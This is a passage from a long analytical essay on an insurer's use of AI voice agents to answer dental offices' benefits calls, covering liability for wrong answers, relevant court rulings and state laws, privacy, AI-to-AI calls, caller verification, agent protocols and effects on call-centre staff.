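The insurer can save money when the AI agent understates a patient's coverage. If the patient puts off a crown because of the wrong figure, the insurer has no claim to pay. Nobody is likely to complain, because neither the patient nor the dental office learns that the figure was wrong.

### A statement, an estimate and a promise

A *statement of benefits* describes the plan and the patient's record at the time of the call. A *pre-treatment estimate* also gives an expected payment but doesn't commit the insurer to it. A *promise to pay* would commit the insurer to an amount even if the plan required less.

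An AI agent can slip from stating benefits to promising payment without anyone intending it. "The record shows $400 left today" is a statement of benefits, while "We'll pay $400 for the crown next Thursday" sounds like a promise, even though both come from the same field in the same record. An insurer should therefore control the wording of the answer as well as the figure in it.

Insurers commonly warn callers that verifying benefits does not guarantee payment. Guardian gives a similar warning about its optional pre-treatment reviews, saying "the amount we tell you we expect to pay is an estimate". It says the amount can change depending on how much of the maximum remains, whether the dentist is in the network, and whether the patient still has coverage.

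The review sounds firmer in a separate leaflet about Guardian's dental plans, posted by Cook County, Illinois. Guardian keeps an approved pre-determination on file until the dentist does the work, and it doesn't expire unless the patient's eligibility changes (Guardian, 2023). The claim then skips the review process. This seems close to a promise that Guardian won't reconsider whether the tooth needs a crown, but it doesn't guarantee a dollar amount, since another dentist's claim could still use up the maximum.

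A certificate from Guardian (2019) also restricts who may bind the company "by any statement or promise" about a contract, and denies people who sell its policies any authority to change their terms. Guardian would presumably argue that an AI agent has no such authority either.

Guardian's three reasons for a changed estimate can all arise after it gives the estimate. The warning is fair in those cases, because nobody could have given the office a better answer at the time. It is a much weaker excuse when the AI agent reports a full maximum while Guardian's own record shows $400, because that answer is already false when the agent gives it.

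### Should an insurer stand by its AI agent's answers?

The argument for making Guardian pay for a wrong answer is that Guardian chose the AI agent, the dental office relied on the agent's answer, and the office couldn't check it. If all three are true, it seems unfair to bill the patient.

The insurer chose the AI agent, but it also chose and trained its representatives. If a representative misread the record in the same way, the patient would owe the same $800. So the insurer's choice of the agent doesn't justify a stricter rule for software than for people, though it helps show who can prevent the error. The insurer can audit calls, correct the software and negotiate penalties with the vendor, while the dental office can't do any of these.

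Despite the warning, it seems reasonable for offices to rely on the insurer to read its own records correctly, while accepting the risk that the figures will change later. Office staff have heard the warning many times and know about that risk. But the insurer runs the phone line so that offices can give patients a price, and they would have little reason to call if they took the warning to mean that any figure might simply be wrong.

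The claim that the office couldn't check is the weakest of the three. Guardian lets dentists in its network verify eligibility online, and a careful office could often confirm the remaining maximum in an insurer's portal within a few minutes. But the office might not know to look for a limit that the AI agent left out, and a portal that uses the same out-of-date record would show the same error. Requiring a second check after every call would also remove much of the reason for calling.

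A written summary after each call would help more, and software can send one for almost nothing. If the AI agent looked up tooth 13 instead of tooth 30, the summary would show tooth 13, and the office could spot the mistake before quoting a price. An office that ignored a clear summary would have a much weaker complaint.

There are serious arguments against honoring wrong answers. In an employer-funded plan, the employer would have to pay for them unless the insurer agreed to. Two colleagues on the same plan could get different benefits because one dentist's office received a wrong answer. Offices might also call repeatedly until they got a generous one.

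A narrower rule would avoid most of these problems. The insurer would pay the difference from its own money, whether an AI agent or a representative gave the wrong answer, if the answer contradicted the record at the time, the office had asked about the right patient and treatment, and the patient had gone ahead because of the quote. The plan's terms would stay the same for everyone. An office would gain little by calling repeatedly, because the insurer could find the earlier correct answers in its recordings.

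This rough estimate of the rule's cost uses invented assumptions. If 1% of a million answers a year are wrong, and a quarter of those lead patients to get treatment after a quote that is $175 too low on average, the insurer would pay 2,500 × $175 = $437,500 a year. With 5% wrong it would pay about $2.2 million, and with 0.1% wrong, about $44,000. The rule would give the insurer a direct financial reason to improve accuracy, which it mostly lacks when patients pay for the errors.

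### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A Canadian tribunal has considered these premises in a dispute over an airline's chatbot. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's website chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The same reply linked to a page that said passengers could not apply after traveling. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for $1,630.36 (Canadian) and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the application.

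In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care and negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Rivers calculated that the tickets would have cost $979.48 with the bereavement discount. He ordered Air Canada to pay the $650.88 difference between that and the price Moffatt paid, plus interest and fees, for a total of $812.02.

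Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what the chatbot told Moffatt. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. He also rejected the argument that Moffatt should have read the linked page, since a customer has no reason to trust one part of a company's website more than another. If an American court reasoned the same way, an insurer couldn't blame the AI agent, and having a portal would not by itself excuse a wrong answer on the phone.

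The decision is a weak precedent, however. It comes from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia and doesn't bind American courts. The legal scholar Steve Hedley (2024), in an email to other academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. *A Word of Caution*, from the law firm McMillan, points out that it isn't clear the chatbot used AI.

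The ruling also leaves open whether a warning would protect the company. Air Canada said its contract terms protected it but never gave the tribunal the relevant part of the contract, so Rivers found that it had not proved this defense. An insurer would be unlikely to make the same mistake. A court might also expect more checking from a dental office, which verifies benefits every day, than from a grieving passenger.

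A later American court gave more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia judge rejected a radio host's defamation claim over a false statement ChatGPT had produced about him, partly because OpenAI warned users about such errors and partly because the journalist who read the statement didn't believe it. Defamation has different rules, and ChatGPT is a general-purpose tool. A benefits line exists to give one company's figures to people who will use them, so a general warning should count for less there.

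### Employer plans and the ruling of August 2026

The recent ruling most relevant to American dental offices concerns the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) and does not involve AI. ERISA is a 1974 federal law that governs most benefit plans offered by private employers. It overrides, or *preempts*, state laws that "relate to" those plans. Lawyers have argued for decades about how broadly to interpret that phrase.

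Under ERISA, patients can sue for benefits due under the terms of their plan. That doesn't help the patient with the crown, because the plan paid the $400 its terms required. Members can also appeal to the insurer. Under the Santa Clara guide, they have 180 days to appeal a denial, and Guardian normally has 60 days to review the appeal. The review could correct a payment that broke the plan's rules, but the patient with the wrong quote would be asking for more than the plan provides.

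ERISA does not give dentists their own claim to plan benefits. A patient can often assign their claim to the dentist, but many plans forbid this, and even with an assigned claim the dentist could recover only what the plan owed. Dentists in a network can sue under their network contracts if the insurer pays less than the agreed rate. Dentists outside the network are left with a possible claim under state law that the insurer misled them.

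Judge Marsha Berzon (2026) allowed such a claim to go forward in *Healthcare Ally Management of California, LLC v. WSP USA, Inc*. She wrote for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. According to the complaint, a surgery center called the insurer Aetna before operating on a patient. Aetna said the patient's employer plan would pay a rate based on local prices, not the lower Medicare rate. The plan then paid the Medicare rate, about 5% of the bill.

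Berzon held that ERISA does not preempt a negligent misrepresentation claim in these circumstances. She reasoned that the surgery center's complaint concerned what Aetna had said on the phone, and would have been the same whatever the plan's terms were. Ruling otherwise, she wrote, would let plans misstate coverage to healthcare providers "with impunity". The Fifth, Eighth and Eleventh Circuits had already allowed similar claims. In one of those cases, *Access Mediquip* (Judge Reavley, 2011), a medical device supplier sued over calls to UnitedHealthcare.

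The court did dismiss a claim of *promissory estoppel*, which would have held Aetna to its word as though it had made a promise. It followed its 2024 decision in the Cigna dispute over uncollected patient shares. According to Troutman Pepper (2024), another law firm, that decision raised the concern that such claims would let "innumerable phone calls leading to variable results" determine benefits. So in the western states, a provider may recover a loss caused by a false answer about benefits, but can't treat the answer as a promise to pay that rewrites an employer's plan.

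The ruling is recent, and the Ninth Circuit took a different position in December 2025, when it upheld the dismissal of a nearly identical claim by the same company against United. The surgery center's side still has to prove its case. Berzon considered it "far from obvious" that it could, because it must show exactly what the center asked, what Aetna answered and what the center already knew.

#### Applying the ruling to an AI agent

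In California, a negligent misrepresentation is a false statement made "without reasonable ground for believing it to be true". That test is hard to apply to software. A court would probably look at what the insurer knew about the AI agent's reliability, though *Healthcare Ally* doesn't address this.

If so, an insurer that never tested its AI agent on a particular employer's plan might struggle to show reasonable grounds for trusting its answers. An insurer that found an error and left it uncorrected would be in a worse position. In *Access Mediquip*, the supplier's case rested partly on a notice United had given its staff almost two months before the supplier called, telling them to deny such claims. An audit report showing that the AI agent misreads a plan could serve as similar evidence. Ignoring the problem would hardly give an insurer reasonable grounds for trusting the agent, though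 the risk of creating such evidence might tempt insurers to audit less.

Few dentists will sue over one $175 error. But an AI agent can repeat the same error on hundreds of calls about one employer's plan, and the recordings would make the pattern easy to prove. Healthcare Ally, the company suing Aetna, acquired its claim from the surgery center. A similar company could conceivably acquire many small dental claims. Each dentist would still have to show a loss, which might not be possible if the patient paid the full $800.

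The ruling covers healthcare providers outside a plan's network. Its reasoning might extend to dentists inside the network, but their contracts with the insurer could specify how far they may rely on a verification call.

Employers also have a stake in these calls. Santa Clara University, like Exelixis, funds its own dental plan and is "solely responsible and liable" for benefits, while Guardian only administers the plan. In the Aetna case, the surgery center's successor sued the employer as well as the insurer. Mayer Brown advises employers to monitor how their administrators respond to these calls. An employer with a Guardian plan therefore has good reason to ask how often the AI agent is right.

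Mayer Brown also suggests that administrators send providers the relevant plan terms and a warning to make their own determination. This could defeat a provider's claim that it was justified in relying on the call. The plan terms would be useful to dental offices, more so than the warning.

### State rules that make some answers binding

State law matters more when the patient bought the plan directly or works for a government employer, because ERISA doesn't normally cover those plans. Berzon had "no doubt" that the surgery center's claim could have proceeded if the patient had bought the insurance from Aetna. State insurance rules also apply to plans that an employer buys from an insurer, but generally not to plans that the employer funds itself. A dental office may not be able to tell from a Guardian member card which kind of plan the patient has.

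Several states have made one type of advance answer binding. Under Illinois's *215 ILCS 5/355d*, a dental insurer generally may not deny a claim for a procedure it included in a *prior authorization*, a statement that the plan covers the procedure at a specific amount. One exception applies when the patient reaches a benefit limit through treatment after the authorization. This exception would not apply if the insurer had overlooked a five-year limit on crowns that was already in effect. The patient therefore bears the cost of later changes, but the insurer bears the cost of at least some of its own mistakes.

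The North Dakota Legislative Assembly has adopted a similar rule. Nevada's version, which FindLaw reproduces, makes an exception when the patient's condition changes and the treatment is no longer medically necessary. These laws resemble the *Dental Benefits Contracting Model* (2025), a draft law from NCOIL, a national organization of state legislators, that has no legal force until a state enacts it. According to ADA News' *National Council of Insurance Legislators push for transparency in dental insurance bills*, the model would bar insurers from denying authorized procedures unless an exception applies.

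An ordinary phone answer probably doesn't qualify as a prior authorization. Oklahoma's statute, as reproduced in PocketLaw's *Prohibition on denial of claim in a prior authorization*, requires that the authorization be verifiable by letter, fax, email or similar means, and that it respond to a request in the insurer's own format. A spoken answer such as "50%, with $400 left" doesn't meet these requirements. If the AI agent also faxes the figures, the answer comes closer, but the office still hasn't submitted the required request. Offices that want protection for an expensive crown should use the formal process.

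Texas has a stronger rule. A 2005 version of the Texas law, published by Justia, defines *verification* as "a reliable representation" that the insurer will pay for proposed care. Under FindLaw's *Texas Insurance Code*, an insurer that gives a verification generally can't deny or reduce payment for care within the next 30 days, and a contract can't waive the rule. Public.Law's *Tex. Ins. Code Section 843.347* has a similar definition for health maintenance organizations. Neither rule clearly covers dental benefits. If a state applied the Texas approach to dental calls, insurers might refuse to give figures by phone, so a binding rule would work best if insurers also had a duty to answer.

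### Privacy, recording and disclosure

The clearest legal duties on these calls concern patient privacy rather than whether the $400 is right. HIPAA's privacy rules apply to dental insurers and to contractors that handle patient information for them. Sierra would need a contract that limits what it can do with the information and requires it to maintain safeguards and report breaches. Any AI company that processes patient information from the calls for Sierra would need similar terms. Sierra could use patient records to improve its own products only as far as the contract and the privacy rules allow.

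HIPAA permits an insurer to discuss benefits with a dental office for payment purposes without the patient's signature, but the insurer must take reasonable steps to verify who is calling. If the AI agent reads out the wrong patient's record, this may be a breach that the insurer has to report to that patient within 60 days of discovering it. Federal regulators and state attorneys general enforce HIPAA, but patients can't sue under the law itself.

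Federal law allows a company to record its own calls, but California and some other states require everyone on a confidential call to consent, which is why so many calls begin with a recording notice. The vendor may need consent too. In *Taylor v. ConverseNow* (2025), a federal judge in California let a customer proceed with a privacy suit against the vendor whose AI assistant had taken her pizza order, because the vendor allegedly could use the calls to improve its own products.

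Recordings are also the best evidence in a dispute over what the AI agent said, and the insurer usually holds them. Mayer Brown advises plan administrators to review their recording policies because a recording could end a weak legal claim early. A recording could also help prove a valid one. A dental office should write down the time of the call and any reference number, since the dental claim that reveals the error may not arrive for weeks.

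#### Insurance regulators

In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, through which state regulators coordinate, adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. About half the states had issued it by 2025. Under the bulletin, regulators expect an insurer to have a written program for managing AI, to examine its vendors' systems, and to seek contract terms that allow audits and cooperation with regulators. The bulletin mostly describes how existing insurance law applies to AI and doesn't set an accuracy standard for phone calls.

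Guardian's home state of New York issued its own guidance in July 2024, but it covers underwriting and pricing. State laws against unfair insurance practices may be more relevant to calls about benefits. They typically forbid insurers from misrepresenting coverage knowingly or so often that it amounts to a business practice. An error that the insurer knew about and let the AI agent repeat for months might violate these laws, though a single misheard tooth number would hardly do so.

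#### Telling callers, and offering a person

At the end of 2025, no general federal statute required a company to tell callers that an AI agent had answered, or to offer them a person. The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that its robocall restrictions cover AI-generated voices, but those restrictions apply to calls that a company places.

State rules on AI disclosure are patchy. Utah requires a business to disclose its use of generative AI in a consumer transaction if the customer clearly asks. California's 2019 bot law covers deceptive online conversations meant to influence a sale or a vote. Neither law fits a call between a dental office and an insurer very well. A member calling about their own plan has a better claim to protection under a consumer law than a receptionist does.

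Guardian could have the AI agent identify itself in its greeting and offer a representative on request. This takes a few seconds and lets callers decide how carefully to check the answer. But an insurer shouldn't treat the disclosure as permission to be less accurate, because callers who know that software is reading the record still expect the answer to be correct.

In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego and Jim Justice introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act, which would require companies to disclose when they use AI on customer service calls and to transfer callers to a person in the United States on request. If it passed, Guardian would have to keep enough representatives to take those calls, no matter how many questions the AI agent could answer. The bill will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

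## When the dental office's caller is also an AI

On October 9, 2026, less than a month before Guardian announced its agreement with Sierra, Insurance Business reported a warning from Guardian's technology chief that AI agents were already calling insurers. Some of the calls Sierra's agents answer will therefore come from software that dental offices use so their staff don't have to phone.

There don't seem to be good public figures on how many callers are AI. Reality Defender, which sells software for detecting AI-generated speech, says AI callers now check eligibility and chase claim status "at volumes no staffing plan anticipated", but it has an obvious commercial reason to say this. Its claim that most AI callers are legitimate is more believable because it doesn't help sales.

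### Software that waits on hold

SuperDial is one company that phones insurers for dental offices. According to SuperDial's *Let us handle your Dental Insurance Phone Calls*, electronic checks, portals and faxes are "hardly ever enough". An office connects SuperDial to its practice software and writes a script of questions. When the office adds a patient, SuperDial's AI agent phones the insurer, works through the recorded menu, waits on hold, asks the questions and writes the answers into the practice software. If the agent can't finish, a person at SuperDial takes over.

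SuperDial says it makes over 10,000 calls a month for one customer, West Coast Dental, and has shortened the time the group waits for payment, though it doesn't say by how much. If the volume is right, eight or nine customers of that size would account for a million calls a year, though to many insurers and not just Guardian.

The billing company eAssist keeps people in charge of the work. Its technology chief, Jason Orgill, described three steps in My Social Practice's *Why Your AI Insurance Verification Might Be Costing You Patients (And Money)* (2025): an electronic eligibility check, then software that copies details from the insurer's portal, then a phone call by a person for complex procedures. Orgill said that startups pitch full automation to eAssist every week and end up asking for human help. eAssist sells human help, so one would expect it to say this. The interview is also more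 than a year old, and voice agents have improved a lot since then. Still, SuperDial has a human fallback team, so it evidently doesn't trust its software with every call either.

Dental offices will still want AI callers after Guardian has removed the wait on hold. Sierra's AI agent can pick up at once, but a receptionist still has to spend several minutes giving numbers and writing down answers, and only software at the office's end saves that time.

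### Guardian's calls to dentists

Guardian also uses AI agents for outgoing calls. Under a separate agreement, SuperDial phones dental offices to confirm their details in Guardian's directory, such as location, phone number and whether they are in the network. In its announcement, SuperDial gives no call volumes or results. It says the aim is to make these calls more efficient and consistent, with less manual work in call centers.

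SuperDial thus works for dental offices that call insurers and for an insurer that calls dental offices. Its software could call Guardian about a dental office's patient and later call that office on Guardian's behalf. SuperDial has to keep the two customers' data separate, but with the office's permission it could presumably answer Guardian's directory questions from the office's files, without a call.

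The dental office may also use software to answer its phone. My Social Practice, for example, sells dental offices an AI receptionist called Annie that takes calls after hours. A benefits call between two AI agents is harder than a directory call, which should be fairly easy because it covers a handful of facts that the office knows about itself.

### A call with an AI agent at each end

Suppose SuperDial's software, or something like it, calls Guardian in place of Dana at Elm Street Dental. The patient who wants a crown has $400 left of the annual maximum, and the software needs to find that out. Guardian and the dental office both store this amount as a number, but the two AIs have to exchange it as speech.

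| Stage | Form of the $400 | A possible error |
|---|---|---|
| Guardian's record | A number in a field | A recent claim is missing, so the number is too high |
| Guardian's AI agent writes a reply | A sentence | The model swaps the $400 with the $50 deductible |
| The reply goes down the phone line | Sound | A gap in the audio swallows "four" |
| The caller's software recognizes the speech | Text | "Four hundred" becomes "a hundred" |
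| The caller's language model fills in the script | An answer to one question | The model enters $400 as the plan's full annual maximum |
| The office's practice software | A number in a field | The field doesn't show when the insurer gave the figure |

A direct data exchange would have the same problems with a missing claim and an undated field, but it would avoid the other errors.

The caller might give six facts (tax ID, member number, date of birth, procedure, tooth and treatment date) and get six back (percentage, deductible, remaining maximum, frequency limit, waiting period and last crown). If each fact independently has a 99% chance of being conveyed correctly, all twelve will be correct in about 89% of calls (0.99¹²). Mistakes in the member number or date of birth usually make the lookup fail, so the software detects them. Mistakes in the six answers are more dangerous because the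 answers don't have to match anything. At the same 99% accuracy, about 6% of calls would put at least one wrong answer into the patient's file.

The 99% is invented, and the true rate could be higher or lower. All three voice systems in the freight negotiation test scored below 99% on spoken amounts, but the test used recordings of a person speaking Spanish. A synthetic voice that reads figures clearly should be easier to understand.

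Reading the answers back would remove most of these errors. If the calling software repeats each answer and Guardian's code checks it against the record, catching nine errors in ten, the share of calls that end with a wrong answer falls from about 6% to 0.6%. The repetition isn't a problem when both sides are AI agents. The calling software can also reject impossible answers, such as a remaining maximum larger than the plan's annual maximum.

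#### What Dana would have said

Reading back doesn't help with questions the caller never asks. Dana's call ended in a handoff only because she mentioned the crown the patient had received under another insurer.

The office's script might ask only for the date of the last crown on a tooth. The AI agent answers "none on record", the calling software records the answer, and both companies count the call as a success. The answer matches Guardian's record, so an audit would pass the call too, even if that record is missing an earlier crown. To catch the omission, the office's script would have to compare the answer with the patient's dental history, which the practice software may well contain, and ask about any difference.

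If the calling software does ask, both AI agents may end up bringing in people. Guardian's AI agent passes the question to a representative, who asks what the previous insurer paid for. The calling software doesn't have that information, so it brings in its own fallback staff. It seems reasonable to have people discuss the patient's crown at that point.

#### Recognizing another machine

Calling software also has to identify what has answered the phone. *Detect voicemail and IVR with outbound phone agents* (Mou and Fields, 2026) describes a tool from the voice software company LiveKit that sorts each outgoing call into one of four classes: a human, a voicemail box, a recorded menu or an unavailable line, with no class for another AI agent.

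If the dental office's AI caller mistakes Guardian's AI agent for a phone menu, it may wait for options that never come or press keys at random points. Treating it as a human probably works better, but then both sides waste time on courtesies and may each pause to let the other speak. It would be simpler if both AI agents identified themselves in their first sentence. Guardian's agent could then skip the small talk, give the answers in a fixed order and pause for confirmation after each.

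### Proving who is calling

When software says it is calling for Elm Street Dental, Guardian needs to confirm that the software's owner works for Elm Street and that Elm Street is treating the patient. The usual security questions can't confirm either, because a correct tax ID, member number and date of birth show only that the caller has obtained them.

The same weakness exists when people call, but a person can make only one call at a time. Someone with a stolen list of member numbers and birth dates could use software to place hundreds of calls at once and collect the patients' dental records. An insurer could watch for a sudden increase in an office's calls, but an honest office's calls would also increase when it signs up with a company like SuperDial.

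It would help if offices registered their calling company through the insurer's portal. The insurer could give the company a code to enter on the keypad for each call, and the office could cancel the code when it changed vendors. Single-use codes would be safer because a thief couldn't reuse one from an old recording.

Websites have better tools than phone networks for identifying AI agents. AAIF describes Web Bot Auth, a standard that lets an AI agent sign its web requests so that a website can verify its identity. The internet company Cloudflare led the drafting. Phone networks can verify a calling number, but not the authority of the software behind the voice. poppy.md's *Poppy vs MCP, A2A, UCP, ACP, TAP* (2026), a comparison of standards for AI agents, separates proof of an agent's identity from proof that the customer has allowed it to act. Even with a signature, Guardian could be certain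 that SuperDial was calling and still not know whether Elm Street had asked it to.

Offices have the reverse problem with Guardian's outgoing calls. An AI agent that claims to represent Guardian and asks for the practice's details could belong to a fraudster. A wary receptionist can hang up and call Guardian's published number, though a different AI agent may answer.

#### Detecting AI callers

An insurer could try to detect AI callers by their voices instead of asking them to identify themselves. Suppose one caller in ten is an AI agent, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 2% of human callers. In a million calls, it would flag 95,000 AI agents and 18,000 people, so nearly one flagged caller in six would be human.

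How much these false alarms matter depends on how the insurer responds to them. Hanging up would cut off 18,000 office workers a year. Offering flagged callers a faster exchange would do little harm, because a person could decline. Reality Defender similarly argues that the rate of false alarms determines which responses a company can safely automate. It also says that blocking AI callers is the wrong goal because most are doing work their customers asked for. This seems right for benefits calls, where a blocked office would have someone phone again and ask for a representative.

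#### More copies of the patient's data

When both callers are AI agents, more companies handle the patient's information. The dental office, the calling company, Sierra and Guardian may each keep a recording or transcript, and the suppliers of each agent's speech and language models may also process the audio or text. HIPAA requires contracts with the vendors that handle this information, and SuperDial says it has them with the third parties that process its data.

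Contracts don't prevent theft, however. Orgill, who has trained as an ethical hacker, warned in the interview with My Social Practice about "robots talking to robots" and storing the calls to train their models. He argued that a company becomes a target once it stockpiles patient data, and advised keeping data separate and deleting it early. But the recording may be the office's best evidence if the AI agent gave a wrong answer. A sensible compromise might be to keep a short written log of the questions and answers until the insurer has paid the claim, and to delete the audio much sooner.

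A standard script can also expose more patient information than the office needs. If the office asks forty questions about every patient because extra questions take little effort, the crown and denture history of a patient coming in for a cleaning will end up in several more systems. Guardian could limit this by returning only what the planned treatment requires.

### Whether cheaper calls mean more calls

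A dental office that pays its staff to phone has to ration its calls. Suppose an office verified a patient's benefits when booking a crown, and there is a 3% chance that another dentist's claim has since made its quote wrong by $175. A second check before treatment is then worth about $5 (3% × $175), which would justify a $2 call by software but not $10 of a receptionist's time.

SuperDial already lets offices set rules to repeat calls after a chosen interval. An office might have its software check every patient's benefits at booking and again the day before treatment, and call about each unpaid claim twice a week. The checks before treatment would be useful, but the calls about unpaid claims would mostly get the same answer as last time.

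AI callers could raise Guardian's costs considerably. At the invented prices used earlier, a million calls cost Guardian $2.85 million. If offices responsible for a fifth of those calls switch to software and then call three times as often, the total rises to 1.4 million calls and the cost to $3.99 million. The extra $1.14 million would cancel more than a third of Guardian's savings from automation. But the repeat calls would probably be easier than average, and if Sierra's AI agents resolved all of them at $1.50 each, they would add only $600,000.

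Automatic repeat calls would also make results harder to measure. If the contract counts a call as resolved only when the office doesn't call again within seven days, good answers to an office whose software calls every three days would count as failures, and Sierra would lose its fee for them. If the contract counts every answered question as a result, Sierra could collect a fee twice a week for repeating that a claim is still pending. Guardian could avoid both problems by notifying the office when the claim's status changes, so the office has no reason to keep asking.

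### Whether AI-to-AI calls are a stopgap

Having two computers read numbers to each other over the phone seems absurd, because both sides already store the information as data, and sending it directly would be cheaper and more exact. These calls may be a stopgap that both sides will soon replace with a direct exchange.

Both sides hold most of the answers as data fields, including the percentage, the deductible and the remaining maximum. But some exceptions, such as the one for porcelain crowns on back teeth, may exist only in the plan's text. The data may also be old, since Orgill says some insurers' databases are a week behind, and a direct exchange would still pass on any outdated figures.

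A direct exchange is also cheaper per question, but somebody has to build and maintain it. Suppose this costs one insurer $50,000 a year and saves $2 for each call it replaces. The insurer would break even at 25,000 calls a year. Guardian's million calls are forty times that number, but an insurer with 5,000 calls a year would lose $40,000 a year.

The prediction that both sides will adopt it is the weakest part of the argument. Insurers have had a standard electronic eligibility transaction for years, but its replies still often omit the limits that determine a patient's bill. Some insurers still require paper claims, according to Orgill. Phone calls, by contrast, work with every insurer from the first day and require no agreements, so a company like SuperDial can use one calling system to reach insurers of any size.

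AI callers could delay the change, because offices whose software makes the calls have less reason to complain about poor electronic replies. Insurers would instead bear the burden of paying to answer a growing number of calls. Since they are also the ones who can improve the replies, that expense might eventually speed up the change.

Guardian's AI agents need a lookup that returns a patient's benefits for a particular treatment, which is the best reason to expect a change at Guardian. If Guardian builds one good enough for Sierra's software, it will have done much of the work needed to connect dental offices directly. The remaining work is largely securing the connection and agreeing on a format. These calls are therefore probably a stopgap for ordinary questions to large insurers, but they could last a long time for small insurers and unusual plans.

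### Replacing the call

The simplest way to replace these calls is for insurers to send fuller electronic replies that list the limits and remaining amounts for each procedure. Dental offices' software already sends the inquiries, so insurers would have to do most of the work.

An insurer can also connect its systems directly to another company's software through an application programming interface (API), a set of requests that one program can make of another. Bolivar (2026), in *Guardian's API push raises questions for brokers*, reports that Guardian was the first insurer to offer connections for both member eligibility and policy data with Rippling, a platform that employers use to manage staff. These connections show that Guardian can share such data with outside software, though they don't answer dental offices' questions.

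Insurers' connections to employer platforms are developing unevenly. Mutual of Omaha has been building connections to several platforms, with different functions on each. MetLife and Unum joined Guardian in a Rippling program, but Bolivar notes that the scope of their connections isn't public. He advises insurance brokers to ask which fields update automatically and which still need manual work. A dental office should ask the same about any connection advertised as covering "benefits".

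Where no connection exists, an AI agent can sign in to the insurer's portal and read the figures there. Sierra announced that it had bought Anon, which builds this kind of software, on the same day Guardian announced its agreement. Mason (2026), in *Sierra acquires Anon*, says Anon's AI agents have completed hundreds of thousands of complex tasks and can handle the extra codes that many sites require at sign-in. Because the agent reads text, it can't mishear anything. But the software can fail when the insurer redesigns a page, and the insurer may not want AI agents using the portal.

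Mason also says Sierra's AI agents now handle longer tasks, such as getting prior authorization for a healthcare procedure. Providers normally request that authorization, so one Sierra AI agent might eventually phone another on Guardian's line. Sierra could then send the data internally, but Guardian would want to know how Sierra separates the two customers' information.

#### The Personal Agent Protocol

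Sierra has also proposed a general way for AI agents to deal with companies. On October 6, 2026, it announced the Personal Agent Protocol, nicknamed Poppy, with Meta. A *personal agent* is an AI agent that works for one user. Sierra published a draft three days after the announcement, and the protocol has since reached a finished version 1.0.

The protocol's website, Personal Agent Protocol, describes the problem as all or nothing. A company either blocks an AI agent, or the AI agent signs in with the user's password and can do everything the user can. The protocol adds choices between these two. If an insurer adopted it, a patient could use it to ask about the crown as follows:

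1. The patient's AI agent reads a file at a standard address on the insurer's website. The file lists the insurer's APIs, its own AI agent if it has one, and how to sign in.
2. The AI agent opens a session without signing in, which might be enough for general questions about plans.
3. To ask about the patient's own benefits, it sends the patient to the insurer's sign-in page. The patient allows it to view the account but not to change anything.
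4. The AI agent requests the figures through an API, or in a written conversation with the insurer's AI agent. In a conversation, each side states whether a person or an AI is speaking.
5. The insurer returns the $400 as data. The patient or the insurer can withdraw the permission later.

*Personal Agent Protocol 0.11* (Charles, 2026) describes how software built for the protocol's first draft proves its identity. The AI agent signs its statements with a cryptographic key, and it uses a different user ID for each company so that companies can't match their records of the same person. An insurer would still need to know which member was asking, and it would learn this from the patient's sign-in.

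The protocol fits a patient better than a dental office, which isn't the member and may ask about dozens of patients a day. One solution would be to treat the office as the user. Someone at Elm Street would sign in with the office's portal account and let SuperDial's software view only the benefits of the office's patients. The bank Mercury already lets business customers use the protocol with their accounts, according to PyTorchKR's *Personal Agent Protocol 1.0 공개* (2026), a post on a Korean developers' forum. Version 1.0 also lets industries add features without changing the core protocol. Insurers and dental software companies would still have to agree on how to describe a frequency limit, which they have struggled to do for the electronic reply.

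The protocol has spread quickly among technology companies and retailers. More than 100 companies have joined as design partners, and every Shopify store publishes the file automatically. But the protocol went through four drafts in a month (Lane, 2026, *Poppy Arrived Through The Platforms*), and not all its users have kept up. When PyTorchKR checked three Shopify stores and Mercury on November 17, all four still published version 0.4 files, which an AI agent built only for version 1.0 can't use. Notifications, which could replace repeated calls about a pending claim, are still only planned.

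Companies also have other standards to choose from. Dina (2026), in *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents*, points out that Stripe and Shopify, which back Sierra's protocol, had already joined a rival run by Visa. Decagon's PACT, which also addresses permission, came out on the same day as Sierra's protocol. An insurer may reasonably wait to see which standard lasts.

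The adviser Mark Neely argues in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (2026) that a protocol can specify who gets access but not who is responsible when an AI agent makes a mistake. He also expects the money to go to whoever controls the default permissions and sees the sessions. A written exchange would at least make it easier to tell who was at fault. If Guardian's message lists $400 and the practice software shows $500, the error is at the office's end, and nobody has to listen to a recording to find out.

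Insurers may accept outside AI agents sooner for sales than for benefits questions, because a quote can bring in a new customer, while a benefits answer mostly saves the cost of a phone call. In December, PYMNTS's *Insurers Let AI Agents Shop for Coverage on Their Own Terms* (2026) reported that insurers were opening their sales channels to consumers' AI agents, with conditions.

Guardian doesn't have to wait for an industry standard. When an AI agent calls on behalf of a registered dental office, Guardian's AI agent could offer to send the answers as data to an address on file, and continue by voice if the caller can't accept data. SuperDial would be an obvious company to try this with, since it already works for Guardian and writes the answers from its calls into dental offices' software.

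## What happens to the people who answered the calls

If Sierra's AI agents work, Guardian's representatives will answer far fewer calls, whether a receptionist or software places them. Prestileo's remark about cases that need human judgment is the only hint in Dina's report of what the representatives will do instead. Guardian hasn't disclosed how many people handled these calls, where they worked, or whether Guardian or a contractor employed them.

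Insurers often pay outside firms to staff their phone lines. If a contractor's employees answered the dental calls, Guardian could buy fewer hours from the contractor. Some of those employees might then lose their jobs, even though Guardian could truthfully report that it had laid nobody off.

### Four effects that sound alike

Companies that automate phone work tend to talk about "freeing up" staff, which can describe several quite different outcomes:

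| Effect | What happens to the person | Insurer's own headcount | Likely to appear in a count of AI layoffs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layoff | Loses the job | Falls at once | Only if the company blames AI |
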